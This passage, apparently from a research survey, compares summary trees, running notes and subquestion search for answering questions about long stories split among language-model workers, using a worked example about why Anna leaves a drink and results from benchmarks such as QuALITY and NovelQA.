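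All these figures measure how well a summary reads. Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 checked the summaries against the book, so a clear but false sentence would pass. A root worker also needs facts, and the running note may be better at supplying them. When the proofreaders compared GPT-4's summaries in pairs, they preferred the running note's level of detail in 83% of cases and the tree's in 11%. They preferred the tree's structure by 59% to 35%, and the tree overall by 54% to 44%. The extra detail may partly explain the confusion, because a summary that names more people in the same space has less room to explain who they are.

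*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether either scheme led to better answers by having a model answer questions from the summaries alone. It used 30 public-domain books, ranging from under 20,000 words to over 200,000. Each summary had at most 300 tokens and focused on one genre, such as mystery or romance. The workers therefore knew what sort of information to look for but did not see the questions, so their notes fall between question-blind and question-aware.

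Answers from the tree scored slightly higher than answers from the running note for word overlap with the reference answers. The scores were 22.5 and 21.9 with GPT-4o-mini as the summariser, and 22.4 and 21.9 with a small Llama model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the questions and the reference answers, and Miyazato and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have used knowledge from outside the text.

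Their results by length offer an indirect check on forgetting. If a running note lost more early details with every update, the tree's lead should grow as books get longer. With GPT-4o-mini, the lead did not grow steadily: it was 0.85 points for short books, 0.27 for medium ones and 0.62 for long ones. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because both schemes may have lost nearly all the details that could have made a difference when they reduced 200,000 words to 300 tokens.

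*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) uses a variant of the tree with no single worker at the top. Workers first rewrite dialogue as description, then summarise eight scenes at a time. Other workers compress the joined summaries repeatedly until the text reaches a target length. On 17 novels, its summaries overlapped slightly more with human-written ones than *Chain of Agents* summaries did (18.27 against 17.47). But *NexusSum* used Mistral Large and *Chain of Agents* used Claude 3 Opus, so the difference may not be due to how the workers passed notes.

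When asked for a 900-word summary of a film script, Mistral Large wrote an average of 540 words in a single pass and 891 with repeated compression. Longer notes can carry more facts, so a comparison between schemes should check the actual length of the notes rather than rely on the length requested.

Kim and Kim also asked three experts to rate summaries of three Korean television dramas. Their system's summaries scored 4.17 out of 5 for including key events, compared with 3.5 for single-pass summaries. The system's summaries were also longer, averaging 609 words against 219, which alone could explain the difference. But when another worker rewrote them to an average of 234 words, the score for key events stayed at 4.17 and readability rose from 2.17 to 3.67. Three dramas are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a final rewrite can shorten the notes without losing the main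 events. The rewrite may lose smaller facts, and in the NarrativeQA test the last round of summarising did lower the score.

None of these studies settles which scheme a reading experiment should use. A direct test would give both schemes the same model, chunks and questions, and let the root worker read the same number of tokens in each. It would also record where in the story the evidence for each question appears. If running notes lose earlier details as they are updated, they should lead to worse answers on questions whose evidence comes early and is never repeated.

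### Anna's drink in both schemes

Suppose the root worker may read 200 tokens of notes about Anna's story. The tree again has a fan-in of five. Each worker below the root writes a note of up to 100 tokens, so the root worker receives two notes. The running note has a limit of 200 tokens. Only the root worker sees the question of why Anna leaves her drink. No experimenter has run this test, so what follows is a reasoned guess about how competent workers would behave.

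In the tree, the worker with chunk 2 has enough room to mention the medicine bottle. That note goes to a worker at height 1, who has to fit five chunks into 100 tokens. This worker probably drops the bottle, because they don't know about the poisoning in chunk 9, which belongs to the other half of the tree. Anna's acts of coldness are split between the halves, and most of the workers who see one may think it too minor to record.

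The first note to reach the root worker might read: "Paul looks after his sick uncle and tidies the sickroom. His cousin Anna is often there." The second might read: "Paul is the kindest of men. A doctor says that somebody poisoned the uncle. Paul brings Anna a drink, which she leaves." The root worker can guess that Anna is afraid of poison but has no reason to think she suspects Paul.

The running note starts with plenty of space, so the second worker can record the bottle and the third can add that Anna was short with Paul. The fourth reads this, sees her do something similar, and writes that she is becoming colder towards him. Whenever one of the next four chunks shows the same thing, its worker has a reason to keep that phrase. Nothing in those chunks gives a worker a similar reason to keep the bottle, so somebody removes the bottle when the note fills up, perhaps around chunk 6. By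 chunk 9 the note contains Anna's coldness and the poisoning, which is a better basis for the right answer than the tree provides.

| Fact | Question-blind tree | Question-blind running note |
|---|---|---|
| Paul moves the bottle (chunk 2) | Probably lost at height 1 | Recorded, then probably dropped |
| Anna grows colder (chunks 3 to 8) | Probably lost | Probably kept as one phrase |
| The narrator praises Paul (chunk 6) | Probably kept | May be kept |
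| Somebody poisoned the uncle (chunk 9) | Kept | Kept |
| Anna leaves the drink (chunk 10) | Kept | Kept |

The running note does better here partly because Anna's coldness builds up over six neighbouring chunks, so each worker can add to what the last one wrote. If the decisive evidence were one striking remark in chunk 1, the tree might preserve it more reliably, since the remark would pass through only two notes on its way to the root worker, instead of ten with the running note.

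Both schemes would work better if workers saw the question before taking notes, since those who know that Anna leaves a drink have a reason to record how she behaves. But the question mentions neither Paul nor poison, and a medicine bottle is ordinary in a sickroom. If the worker with chunk 2 leaves the bottle out of the notes, the doctor's news in chunk 9 comes too late, because neither scheme lets anyone go back and ask what else was in the room.

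## Indexes and search by subquestion

Search by subquestion, unlike a summary tree or a running note, lets the root worker ask for details once they become relevant. If a reply reveals a poisoning, the root worker can go back to an earlier chunk and ask about the medicine.

All the evidence on this method comes from language models, and most of it from stories. But in the systems researchers have tested on stories, the models that answer also read the passages they look up. A root worker that gets only short replies has less information, so it would probably score lower than these systems did.

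### The search loop

Workers write the index in advance, usually as question-blind notes. The search then runs as follows:

1. The root worker reads the question and the index.
2. It picks a chunk and writes a subquestion about it.
3. A new worker reads the subquestion and that chunk, and writes a short reply.
4. The root worker adds the reply to its notes. It then either answers the original question or goes back to step 2.
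5. Once it has used up its subquestions, it has to answer from the notes it has.

Suppose the index has m entries of at most e tokens each, and the root worker may ask B subquestions, with replies of at most r tokens. It then reads at most

m × e + B × r

tokens of notes. For Anna's story, ten entries of 10 tokens and four replies of 25 tokens come to 200, the same allowance that the root worker had with the tree and the running note. The workers who reply read up to 2,400 tokens of the story, in addition to the 6,000 that other workers read to write the index.

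The root worker decides when to stop and can misjudge it. If it accepts the first plausible answer, it may miss evidence against that answer. Ou and Lapata pushed their model to keep searching by forbidding it to answer that the information was not found. A worker that replies from a single chunk should instead be free to report that the chunk doesn't contain the answer, because otherwise it may invent one.

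### Gists of pages

The simplest index is a list of short summaries in story order. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called ReadAgent. A language model divides the text into "pages" by choosing natural places to pause, then shortens each page into a gist. For QuALITY, a page had at most 600 words, and the gists of an average text totaled 650 words, compared with 4,122 for the text itself. The model reads the question and all the gists, then chooses which pages to reread. Those pages replace their gists, and the model answers from the resulting mix of full pages and gists.

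These are the results on 2,086 QuALITY questions with PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the time:

| What the model read before answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One page, found by its similarity to the question | 71.3% |
| All the gists | 77.5% |
| All the gists and one page found by similarity | 82.7% |
| All the gists and one page chosen from the gists | 84.1% |
| All the gists and up to six pages chosen from them | 86.9% |
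| The whole text | 85.8% |

Adding the gists to a page found by similarity raised accuracy by about 11 points. Letting the model use the gists to choose the page added only another 1.5 points. Most of the index's value therefore came from the information in the gists rather than from their use in choosing a page.

The story "Off Course", by Mack Reynolds, shows why. An alien lands on Earth and the government takes him into custody, where he sleeps almost the entire time. The gist of one page mentions this. When the model was asked what happened to him in custody, the similarity search missed that page but returned the ones in which he learns English from a policeman, and the model wrongly answered that he had picked up an accent from his guards. Given the gists, it answered correctly.

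Looking up pages also made the quality of the gists less important. When Lee and colleagues raised the page limit from 400 words to 1,200, the gists became shorter relative to the text, and accuracy from the gists alone fell from 78.9% to 74.0%. When up to five pages could be looked up, accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 85.7%.

ReadAgent's small lead over reading the whole text did not appear with another model, GPT-3.5, which scored 72.1% when it looked up pages one at a time and 73.3% when it read everything. Choosing pages one at a time lets the model use each page to pick the next, but PaLM 2-L scored only 87.2% this way, compared with 86.9% when it chose up to six pages at once. On film scripts the gain was larger, from 58.8% to 64.5%, although the model also read about one more page per question.

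A flat list of gists grows with the text, so for a long enough book the root worker can't read it all. An earlier system called MemWalker instead arranged summaries in a tree and had the model search down from the top. Lee and colleagues rebuilt MemWalker and got 66.7% on QuALITY, well below the score for gists alone, and 11.7% of its searches never finished. Their version may be worse than the original, but MemWalker's developers had also reported a failure rate of 8.6%. Lee and colleagues point out that the top of such a tree contains little detail, and they think a model that has gone down one branch may struggle to go back up and find evidence far away in the text. Anna's story needs evidence from chunks 2 and 10, so a flat list suits it better.

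### Clusters of similar passages

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) also builds a tree of summaries, but it groups passages by similar meaning instead of by position, so two sickroom scenes a hundred pages apart can end up in one summary. It cuts a text into pieces of about 100 tokens, groups them, has a language model summarise each group, and repeats the process with the summaries. A piece can belong to several groups.

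This might help with Anna's story. If the clustering groups the medicine bottle with the doctor's announcement, the worker who summarises them has a reason to mention the bottle. But that worker reads original text from two distant parts of the story, which a strict experiment with one chunk per worker does not allow.

Sarthi and colleagues tried searching the tree level by level and comparing the question with every piece and summary at once. The second method consistently did better, probably because it can retrieve more detail for some questions and more summary for others. However, they made this comparison on research papers. Their best-known result, a 20-point improvement on the previous best QuALITY score, came from combining the tree with GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much the tree contributed.

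Ou and Lapata later ran a more informative test on novels. Their model received either the 20 scenes most similar to the question or the 20 most similar items from a pool of scenes and summaries. Including the summaries raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.1% on LiteraryQA, but made no clear difference on DetectiveQA or NovelQA. When the model gets everything in one batch, a tree of summaries seems to add little.

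### Storylines

In Ou and Lapata's own system, the model instead receives the whole tree and uses it to choose where to look next. Each entry is a storyline, such as two characters' return to an estate, with a title and a short description. Broad storylines divide into narrower ones.

Both methods of building the trees start from descriptions of the scenes. In the top-down method, a language model reads all the descriptions in order and lists the major storylines. It then rereads the descriptions alongside this list and breaks the storylines into narrower ones, until there are four levels. A narrow storyline can belong to more than one broad one. The bottom-up method follows RAPTOR, grouping similar scenes and summarising each group until no useful grouping remains. Top-down trees averaged about 50 entries, while bottom-up trees had between 112 and 192, depending on the set of books.

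The search begins with the 20 scenes whose original text is most similar to the question. The model reads these along with the question and the tree, then either answers or names a storyline. If it names one, the system searches for the storyline's title and adds the 20 most similar scenes. The tree therefore helps the model choose what to search for, but doesn't lead directly to scenes. The model has to answer after at most 10 rounds.

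One search was for the reason two men, Petrina and Irimiás, had been summoned. The first scenes showed them waiting in a government office, but not why they were there. The model next chose a broad storyline about their return, which didn't help, and then a narrower one about their humiliation in the office. This brought up a scene in which a captain tells them that their absence endangered a project. Neither storyline description gave the reason for the summons, and according to both, the men had come to the wrong place. The descriptions were still useful because they mentioned the event the question was about.

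The table compares several ways of searching the same novels with the smaller model, Qwen3-30B.

| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenes, retrieved once | 31.38% | 49.84% | 53.97% |
| 200 scenes, retrieved once | 29.19% | 49.75% | 53.83% |
| Repeated search with the model's own queries | 33.39% | 50.44% | 53.31% |
| Repeated search with bottom-up storylines | 34.06% | 50.99% | 58.64% |
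| Repeated search with top-down storylines | 35.91% | 51.45% | 59.51% |

Retrieving 200 scenes at once did not help. Two hundred scenes of average length come to about 93,000 tokens, more than the average novel in DetectiveQA, so the model probably received nearly the whole text of many of those books. Anna's short story would make only about 13 scenes, so the first request for 20 would return all of them.

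Comparing top-down storylines with the model's own queries shows the effect of the index most clearly, since both allow repeated search. The storylines added 2.5 points on DetectiveQA, 1.0 on NovelQA and 6.2 on LiteraryQA. Judging by the margins of error in the main comparisons, only the LiteraryQA gain is clearly more than chance. LiteraryQA's questions come from plot summaries, and the storyline descriptions are in effect another plot summary, so the model may have found some of the answers in the index itself, much as ReadAgent did in its gists.

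The top-down system also beat the best rival system in all six combinations of model and question set, by 1.0 to 3.2 points, but only the two leads on NovelQA were statistically clear. With the smaller model, the best rival on NovelQA was direct reading, which trailed by 2.7 points. Ou and Lapata truncated any novel that didn't fit in the model's window, which put direct reading at a disadvantage because some questions may have concerned pages the model never received. Top-down trees also beat bottom-up ones in all six combinations, though never by more than two points.

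### Workers who ask for more chunks

*Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets each worker direct its own search, whereas in the systems described so far one model directs it. Each worker reads one chunk and the question, then writes down any evidence and a tentative answer. The workers read each other's notes, and each chooses which other chunks to read. It reads those one at a time, updating its note after each. The workers then vote on the answer.

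Each update uses the previous note and one new chunk, so this is a running note in which the workers choose the reading order. Yu and colleagues found that the order can change the answer, so they had each worker try every possible order, which means 6 orders for three extra chunks and 120 for five. To save work, the system reuses notes from orders that begin the same way and abandons an order when a chunk proves useless.

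Ou and Lapata ran Tree of Agents on their three sets of questions about novels. It beat the ordinary running note in all six combinations of model and question set, by 1.7 to 8.7 points. It also beat direct reading by 5 to 8 points with the larger model, but with the smaller model it was about 2 points better on two sets and 3 points worse on NovelQA. The workers apparently have to be fairly capable to judge which chunks they need.

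The vote could choose the wrong answer for Anna's story. Suppose the worker with chunk 10 reads the doctor's news in another worker's note, asks for the sickroom chunk and works out that Anna suspects Paul. If most of the others conclude that she isn't thirsty, they will outvote that worker. If a root worker replaced the vote, the experimenter could at least show it the evidence behind each answer.

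### Which questions improved

Ou and Lapata broke down the NovelQA results by type of question, comparing top-down storyline search with Tree of Agents on the smaller model.

| Type of question | Tree of Agents | Storyline search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in one place | 57.11% | 66.29% | +9.18 |
| Evidence in several separate places | 30.71% | 30.47% | −0.24 |
| Plot | 57.80% | 67.34% | +9.55 |
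| Character | 53.18% | 62.15% | +8.97 |
| How often something happens | 23.74% | 22.35% | −1.39 |
| Relations between characters | 42.77% | 38.36% | −4.40 |

The first two rows classify questions by where the evidence is, and the others by subject, so the same question can count in both groups. Storyline search was much better when the answer was in one passage and the model only had to find it. It had no advantage when the evidence was spread out, and both systems answered fewer than a third of those questions correctly.

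The gains would look smaller against a better baseline, because Tree of Agents did worse than direct reading on this set with this model. The 4.4-point loss on relations is less certain, because it represents about seven answers out of only about 156 questions of that type. Ou and Lapata suggest that such questions depend on subtle evidence in particular scenes, which a broad storyline would leave out.

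A fifth of the NovelQA questions ask how often something happens, and many of these probably belong to the group with spread-out evidence. Selective search is poorly suited to them, because counting every visit to a house, for example, requires checking the whole book. The question about Anna's drink also needs evidence from several places, but only a few connected details rather than a full count. The table's result for spread-out evidence doesn't show separately how well search handles questions like that one.

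### Searching with code

A root worker can check a whole text if it doesn't have to pick chunks one by one. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the text in a programming environment and gave the root model little more than the text's length, its opening words and instructions for reaching the rest. The root model writes code that cuts the text into slices, searches them for words, or sends each slice to another model with a question. A loop can send the same subquestion with every slice and store the replies, so the root model doesn't have to write each request.

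The main evaluation covers code, searches through collections of documents, and tasks that require classifying and combining many short items, but it includes no stories. On one such classification task, where the answer depends on almost every line, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the text directly. It scored 36% when it could use code but not question other models, and 56% when it could do both. On a search through 1,000 documents, questioning other models raised the score only from 88% to 91%. This fits the idea that subquestions help most when every part of a text needs careful reading, but the pattern was weaker with a second model, Qwen3-Coder. Questioning other models raised its score by 4.5 points on the first task and lowered it by 10 on questions about code.

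In a reading experiment, the experimenter would also have to stop the root worker from reading the story through its code. In the version of this set-up used in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), one block of code can display up to 20,000 characters, roughly three quarters of Anna's story. A word search that displays the matching sentences also reveals some of the text, though less of it. To prevent this, the environment should return only other workers' replies to the root worker.

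The root worker also has to write good subquestions, and models don't always do this without training. Sandlund gave several untrained models tools for reading part of a document and for passing a task to a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-5.4 and two other models sometimes tried to read everything themselves, and sometimes passed on the original question word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document more sensibly, but created so many copies that it used up $300 on a 100-question test, and it still overcounted. These documents were not stories, and newer models may do better. But passing on the original question would fail in Anna's case, because a worker with chunk 2 that is asked "Why does Anna leave her drink?" can only reply that its chunk doesn't mention a drink.

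### Searching for Anna's reason

Suppose the root worker has the index of ten short entries and may ask four subquestions. The entry for chunk 2 reads "Paul tidies his uncle's sickroom." The entries for chunks 3 to 8 describe ordinary days in the house and leave out Anna's small acts of coldness. The entry for chunk 9 reads "A doctor says somebody poisoned the uncle", and the one for chunk 10 reads "Paul brings Anna a drink." Nobody has run this search, but a good one might go like this:

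| Chunk | Subquestion | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | What does Anna do with the drink? | She thanks Paul and leaves the glass untouched. |
| 9 | Who poisoned the uncle, and how? | The doctor does not know. |
| 2 | Who handled the medicine? | Paul moved a medicine bottle while tidying. |
| 8 | How does Anna behave towards Paul? | She answers him curtly once. |

The first two steps are easy. The question mentions a drink, the index shows where the drink appears, and the entry about poison is an obvious place to look next. After two subquestions, the root worker has a plausible answer, that Anna is afraid of being poisoned, and it might stop before asking whom she suspects.

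The third step is much harder because the index doesn't mention medicine. The root worker has to work out for itself that a sick man probably takes medicine, that someone could have poisoned it, and that whoever tidied the room could have reached it. A vaguer subquestion, such as "What happens in the sickroom?", might only get the reply that Paul tidies up and is kind to his uncle.

Search generally has this weakness because it finds only what someone knows to ask about. The root worker finds the bottle only if it searches for something like it, while a worker that reads the whole story comes across the bottle without looking for it and may recall it when the doctor speaks.

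A more detailed index would help, such as one listing every object a character touches. But in a novel that list would be very long, and the next clue might be a remark instead of an object. The root worker could also ask each worker to name anyone in its chunk who handled food, drink or medicine. That takes ten replies instead of one, but the root worker no longer has to guess the right room. This works because the root worker knows there was a poisoning, and so knows what kind of detail to look for.

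The root worker has less evidence of Anna's coldness. The fourth reply reports a single curt answer, which could just mean she was tired. To discover that she has been growing colder since chunk 3, the root worker would have to ask about her behaviour in six chunks and compare the replies, but by then it has no subquestions left.

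## What no single worker sees: character arcs, foreshadowing and irony

Details like Paul's medicine bottle and Anna's coldness are hard to pass on whether workers write summaries, keep a running note or answer subquestions. Most of the evidence about such details comes from language models reading fiction, and many of those models had the whole text. That limits what the results show about splitting, because splitting accounts only for the details that split readers miss and a whole-text reader catches.

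### Small signs that add up

A character arc is a gradual change in a character, such as Anna's growing distrust of Paul. Suppose she gives him a short answer in chunk 3 and leaves the room when he enters in chunk 5. Each worker sees only one of these acts, which could just mean she is tired or busy, so a worker with space for a few sentences will sensibly report something else. Wu and colleagues raised this problem when discussing the limits of their book summariser. They imagined a book in which small details imply growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, even though the feeling is a main theme. They did not measure how often this happens.

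A short calculation shows how much depends on what workers consider worth reporting. Let a story have n chunks with one sign each, let each worker drop its sign with probability d, and suppose that the root worker needs at least two signs to notice the change. If the workers decide independently, the chance that fewer than two signs arrive is

dⁿ + n(1 − d)dⁿ⁻¹

The first term is the chance that no sign arrives, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. With twelve signs and a drop rate of 90%, they are about 28% and 38%.

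| Signs in the story | Drop rate | Chance that fewer than two arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90% | 66% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.0015% |
| 6, as in Anna's story | 90% | 89% |
| 6, as in Anna's story | 30% | 1.1% |

The drop rates are assumptions. The higher one is for workers who don't know the question, and the lower one is for workers who are told in their prompt that it concerns Anna's behaviour. If telling workers this lowered the rate that much, the root worker would almost never miss a long arc.

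Independence means that one worker's decision doesn't help predict the next worker's. This is doubtful when the workers are calls to the same model with the same instructions, since a model that treats one short answer as trivial will probably treat the others the same way. In the extreme case, the workers either all keep their signs or all drop them, so the chance of failure equals the drop rate. The question-aware workers would then fail 30% of the time, however many signs the story contained. People probably vary more in what they notice, so a group may come closer to the figures in the table.

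In a summary tree, signs can also be lost in the next round of summarising. If workers at height 1 drop half of the signs they receive, the 66% in the first row becomes 88%. But a worker at height 1 who receives two signs may recognise a pattern and keep both, which again breaks the independence assumption, this time helpfully. Two signs may also not be enough, because two short answers suggest that Anna dislikes Paul, but the root worker needs an early sign and a stronger late one to tell that she is growing colder.

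*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge scattered evidence about characters. Models invented events from the earlier lives of 40 characters in 13 books, and the test was to decide whether each event fitted the book. One claimed that Faria, a prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, had studied an Indian medical text and later became an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it partly because he never shows such knowledge in the novel, which a worker who had read only one chunk couldn't tell. A single detail was enough to rule out the invented event in only 94 of the 795 cases.

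People scored 81.7 out of 100 on part of this set, and the best model scored 65.1. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.) That model worked from memory, without any text from the books. With 40 retrieved passages, its score fell to 60.7, while GPT-4o's rose from 57.8 to 62.9. No model in the comparison read a whole book, so the results don't show how much splitting a book lowers the score. Models often reached right answers through faulty reasoning, so a right answer may be luck, and an experimenter should ask the root worker which notes support its answer.

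### Details that matter later

Paul moves the bottle in chunk 2, but only the doctor's news in chunk 9 makes this important. The worker with chunk 2 is right to leave the bottle out, given what it has read, and a more careful worker would probably do the same. The omission therefore counts as task loss.

Authors often make such details hard to spot on purpose. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), an essay by a specialist in modernist fiction, gives the example of mystery novels that introduce the killer as a casual dinner guest. Wu and colleagues also warned that mysteries were a likely problem for their method, because an early detail may not seem important until later, but they didn't measure this either.

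In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 629 pairs of a setup and its payoff from human-written summaries of 148 books. They kept a pair only if a reader who had seen the payoff could recognise the setup as deliberate foreshadowing. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, a boot disappears from a hotel room, and the reader later learns that somebody stole it to give a hound the boot owner's scent. Nearly half of the setups were objects.

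They then had models read each summary one sentence at a time, with a list of unresolved setups, and flag when a payoff occurred. An answer within three sentences of the right place counted as correct. GPT-4.1-mini was correct 58.0% of the time when the list was in ordinary prose, and 69.8% when each setup had a structured record. The most common mistake was flagging a payoff too early. Smaller models did much worse and usually gained less from the records. One Llama model went from 25.8% to 27.3%.

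In this test, the models didn't have to notice the setups, which is the step where the worker with chunk 2 fails. The people who wrote the summaries knew how the books ended, so they had already decided which early details were worth keeping. The structured records also described the expected payoff and the event that would bring it about, which nobody reading a story for the first time knows.

### Statements that another chunk undercuts

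In chunk 6 the narrator calls Paul the kindest of men. A reader who remembers the bottle and then learns about the poison will take this as irony, or as a sign that the narrator is mistaken. The worker with chunk 6 sees only the praise and may report that Paul is kind. The root worker then has false evidence against the right answer, which is worse than no evidence. People make this mistake too, as when the judges in Ought's film-review experiment took "kids" literally. An easy precaution is to have workers record who makes each judgement. If the report is "The narrator calls Paul kind", the root worker can still doubt that he is.

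Irony is also hard for models that read the whole text. For *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025), people with English literature degrees labelled 817 first-person texts from fiction, blogs, forum posts and hotel reviews. The models read each text whole, and none was longer than 1,050 tokens. They did best at spotting verbal signs of unreliability, such as a narrator admitting to forgetting things, where the top F1 score was about 64. The top score was about 36 for recognising narrators whom another character contradicts or who have not outgrown their past unreliability, and about 31 for matching narrators to types such as the madman or the naive observer. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the tasks had two, three and five possible labels. The dataset also excluded narrators who lie on purpose.

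Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested the related skill of noticing when a later part of a story contradicts an earlier one. They took a fact from the first act of a story, had a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten remainder. People checked that this produced a real contradiction. The models being tested then had to decide whether a story contained one. Half of the short stories and slightly more than half of the longer ones were unaltered.

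| Reader of the whole story | Short stories (average 731 words) | Longer stories (average 2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1 | 70% | 61% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. But the results show why an experimenter has to test a whole-text reader first. If that reader scores 61%, splitting the text can lower accuracy by only 11 points before it reaches chance, so the measured loss would look small even if the split workers couldn't find contradictions at all.

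Some of the models' false alarms also matter for irony, because the models mistook a character's bluff or pretended kindness for a plot error. Ahuja and colleagues also tried a small model that compared sentences two at a time without the rest of the story. It was right 53% of the time, and scored only 0.04 out of 1 when it also had to identify the sentences involved. Two sentences can seem to conflict when the story between them explains the difference. Comparing pairs of sentences resembles splitting the story into very small chunks, but this model was also weaker than the ones that read the whole text, so the split may not be the main reason it failed.

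Summaries can introduce contradictions that the original story doesn't have. Ahuja and colleagues had models read whole fairy tales and summarise them in about 1,000 words, then checked for errors with their best detector. It flagged 31% of the original tales and at least 45% of the summaries from each model. In one summary, a dragon in a year-long sleep chases a prince, because the summary leaves out that the dragon's brothers woke him. The detector is unreliable, as the 31% suggests. Still, a root worker who looks for irony by comparing notes will probably find some conflicts that exist only because a worker left something out.

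No published study appears to have compared whole-text and split readers on foreshadowing or irony. The altered stories would suit such a test because the experimenter knows which sentences contradict each other. The experimenter could split each story in two ways, once with the contradictory sentences in the same chunk and once with them in different chunks. If chunk length, workers and questions stay the same, the difference in accuracy would show the effect of separating the two sentences. Testing a whole-text reader as well would show how accurate the answers are without any splitting.

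### Names, flashbacks and narrators

Isolated workers can also lose track of who is who and when things happen. If chunk 4 calls Anna "Miss Grey" and chunk 8 uses her first name, the root worker may think Anna and Miss Grey are two people. If Anna remembers a childhood quarrel in chunk 7, a careless worker may note it as happening just before the poisoning. If a chunk begins after a change of narrator, its worker may not be able to tell who "I" is.

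The experimenter can give every worker a list of names, ask when each event happened, and label each chunk with its narrator. All three help with task loss, but the list and the labels tell workers something from outside their chunks. A list of aliases could reveal a disguise that the plot depends on.

The people who rated Wu and colleagues' book summaries saw faults of this kind. The model credited actions to the wrong person, often got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. It had trouble with *Transcendent Kingdom*, which is not told in chronological order, and with *The Midnight Library*, which moves between universes. It also tended to list events without judging characters' mental states or describing a long chain of events as one development, which reporting an arc requires. Occasionally it chose a quotation that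 misrepresented a character, such as one who was hiding their identity by acting like someone else.

The raters observed these faults, but what caused them is less certain. Wu and colleagues suspected that joining separate summaries made the confusion between characters worse, along with misread pronouns and long dialogues. They had no version of the model that could read a whole book, so they couldn't check. Most workers also saw summaries of what came before, so the faults appeared even with some shared context. The cause of the mistaken marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* is uncertain for the same reasons.

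Only six of the forty books were nonfiction, but they received five of the seven highest average ratings. This fits the idea that a novel leaves more for the reader to work out, though Wu and colleagues call the evidence weak. The model may also have known something about the real people and events.

### A fixed record for every chunk

An experimenter can have every worker fill in the same form instead of writing a free summary. The form can be based on four kinds of question that someone who has understood a short story should be able to answer: where people and things are, what happens when, what causes what, and how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) draws this list from research into human readers. For a split story, beliefs and desires can become "who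 knows what" and "who wants what". A field for anything left unexplained is also useful, though it is not on the paper's list.

Part of the record for Anna's story might look like this:

| Chunk | Who wants what | Who knows what | What moves or changes | What is unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paul wants a tidy room | Nothing new | Paul moves a medicine bottle | Nothing |
| 5 | Anna wants to leave | Nothing new | Anna goes out as Paul comes in | Why she leaves |
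| 9 | The doctor wants to warn the family | The doctor knows that somebody poisoned the uncle | The family learns about the poison | Who did it |
| 10 | Paul wants Anna to have a drink | Nothing new | Paul brings a glass, which Anna leaves | Why she leaves it |

The worker with chunk 2 reports the bottle, even though it seems unimportant, because the form has a box for what moved. The form therefore reduces task loss. It can also reduce aggregation loss, because the root worker can read down a column and notice that Anna's behaviour towards Paul keeps appearing under "unexplained". It may increase local loss if workers invent entries to fill empty boxes, so the instructions should allow "nothing" as an answer.

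A complete record would be far too long. Dunietz and colleagues give an example for a 25-word fragment in which a dog runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. Their record takes about 150 words and is still only partial. With any realistic limit on length, workers would have to choose again what to record, and they might record some other object instead of the bottle. Dunietz and colleagues also describe their questions as a minimum that leaves out a story's message, so even a complete record of an ironic story could miss the point.

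*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar record on whole books. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the chapters and recorded each character's goals and knowledge, the location of objects, and which promises to the reader were still unfulfilled. It also recorded the order of events separately from the order in which the reader learns about them, which helps with flashbacks. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered questions from this material alone. Each question needed evidence from at least two chapters. On the private set, the questions covered who knew what, whether an event came before the narration that revealed it, whether a setup paid off, and combinations of these.

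| What the answering model received | Five private serial novels (176 questions) | Twelve public-domain books (110 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages found by search | 17.6% | 29.1% |
| Narrative records, without a search for the question | 35.8% | 57.3% |
| General-purpose records of dated facts, searched with the question | 57.4% | 58.2% |
| Narrative records, searched with the question | 89.8% | 70.9% |

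The second and fourth rows use the same stored records. Sonnet had often written down the necessary facts, but the answering model did well only when a search picked them out. Without a search, the system packed the records into a limited space, so some relevant entries may never have reached the answering model. A root worker with forms from a 200-chunk novel would also need a way to search them.

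The comparison with general-purpose records is the fairest test of the narrative fields, because Sonnet wrote both kinds of record. On the private novels, the narrative system got 64 questions right that the system using general-purpose records missed, and missed 7 that the latter got right. But the developers of the narrative system also ran the test, and their questions covered the same kinds of thing as their records. Original passages scored low on the private set partly because Saifullah and colleagues removed any question that a single retrieved passage could answer.

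The main results combine questions about setups and payoffs with the other kinds of question, and they don't include a reader given the whole text. They support using a structured record with a good search, but they don't show how far this makes up for the loss from splitting the story.

### Reading the early chunks again

Once the first pass has shown how the story ends, workers can read the early chunks a second time. Each worker gets its chunk with a short summary of the ending: "Somebody poisoned the uncle. Anna later left a drink that Paul had brought her. Report anything here that could be connected." The worker with chunk 2 now has a reason to mention the bottle. This second pass addresses task loss, and the root worker doesn't have to guess which chunk to ask about. Covering chunks 1 to 8 takes eight more calls.

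Wu and colleagues liked the related idea of letting workers high in the tree consult the original text when the summaries were confusing. They left it for later because their models could not take in enough text and the change would have complicated the work. No published test appears to have measured what a second reading adds when each worker still sees only one chunk.

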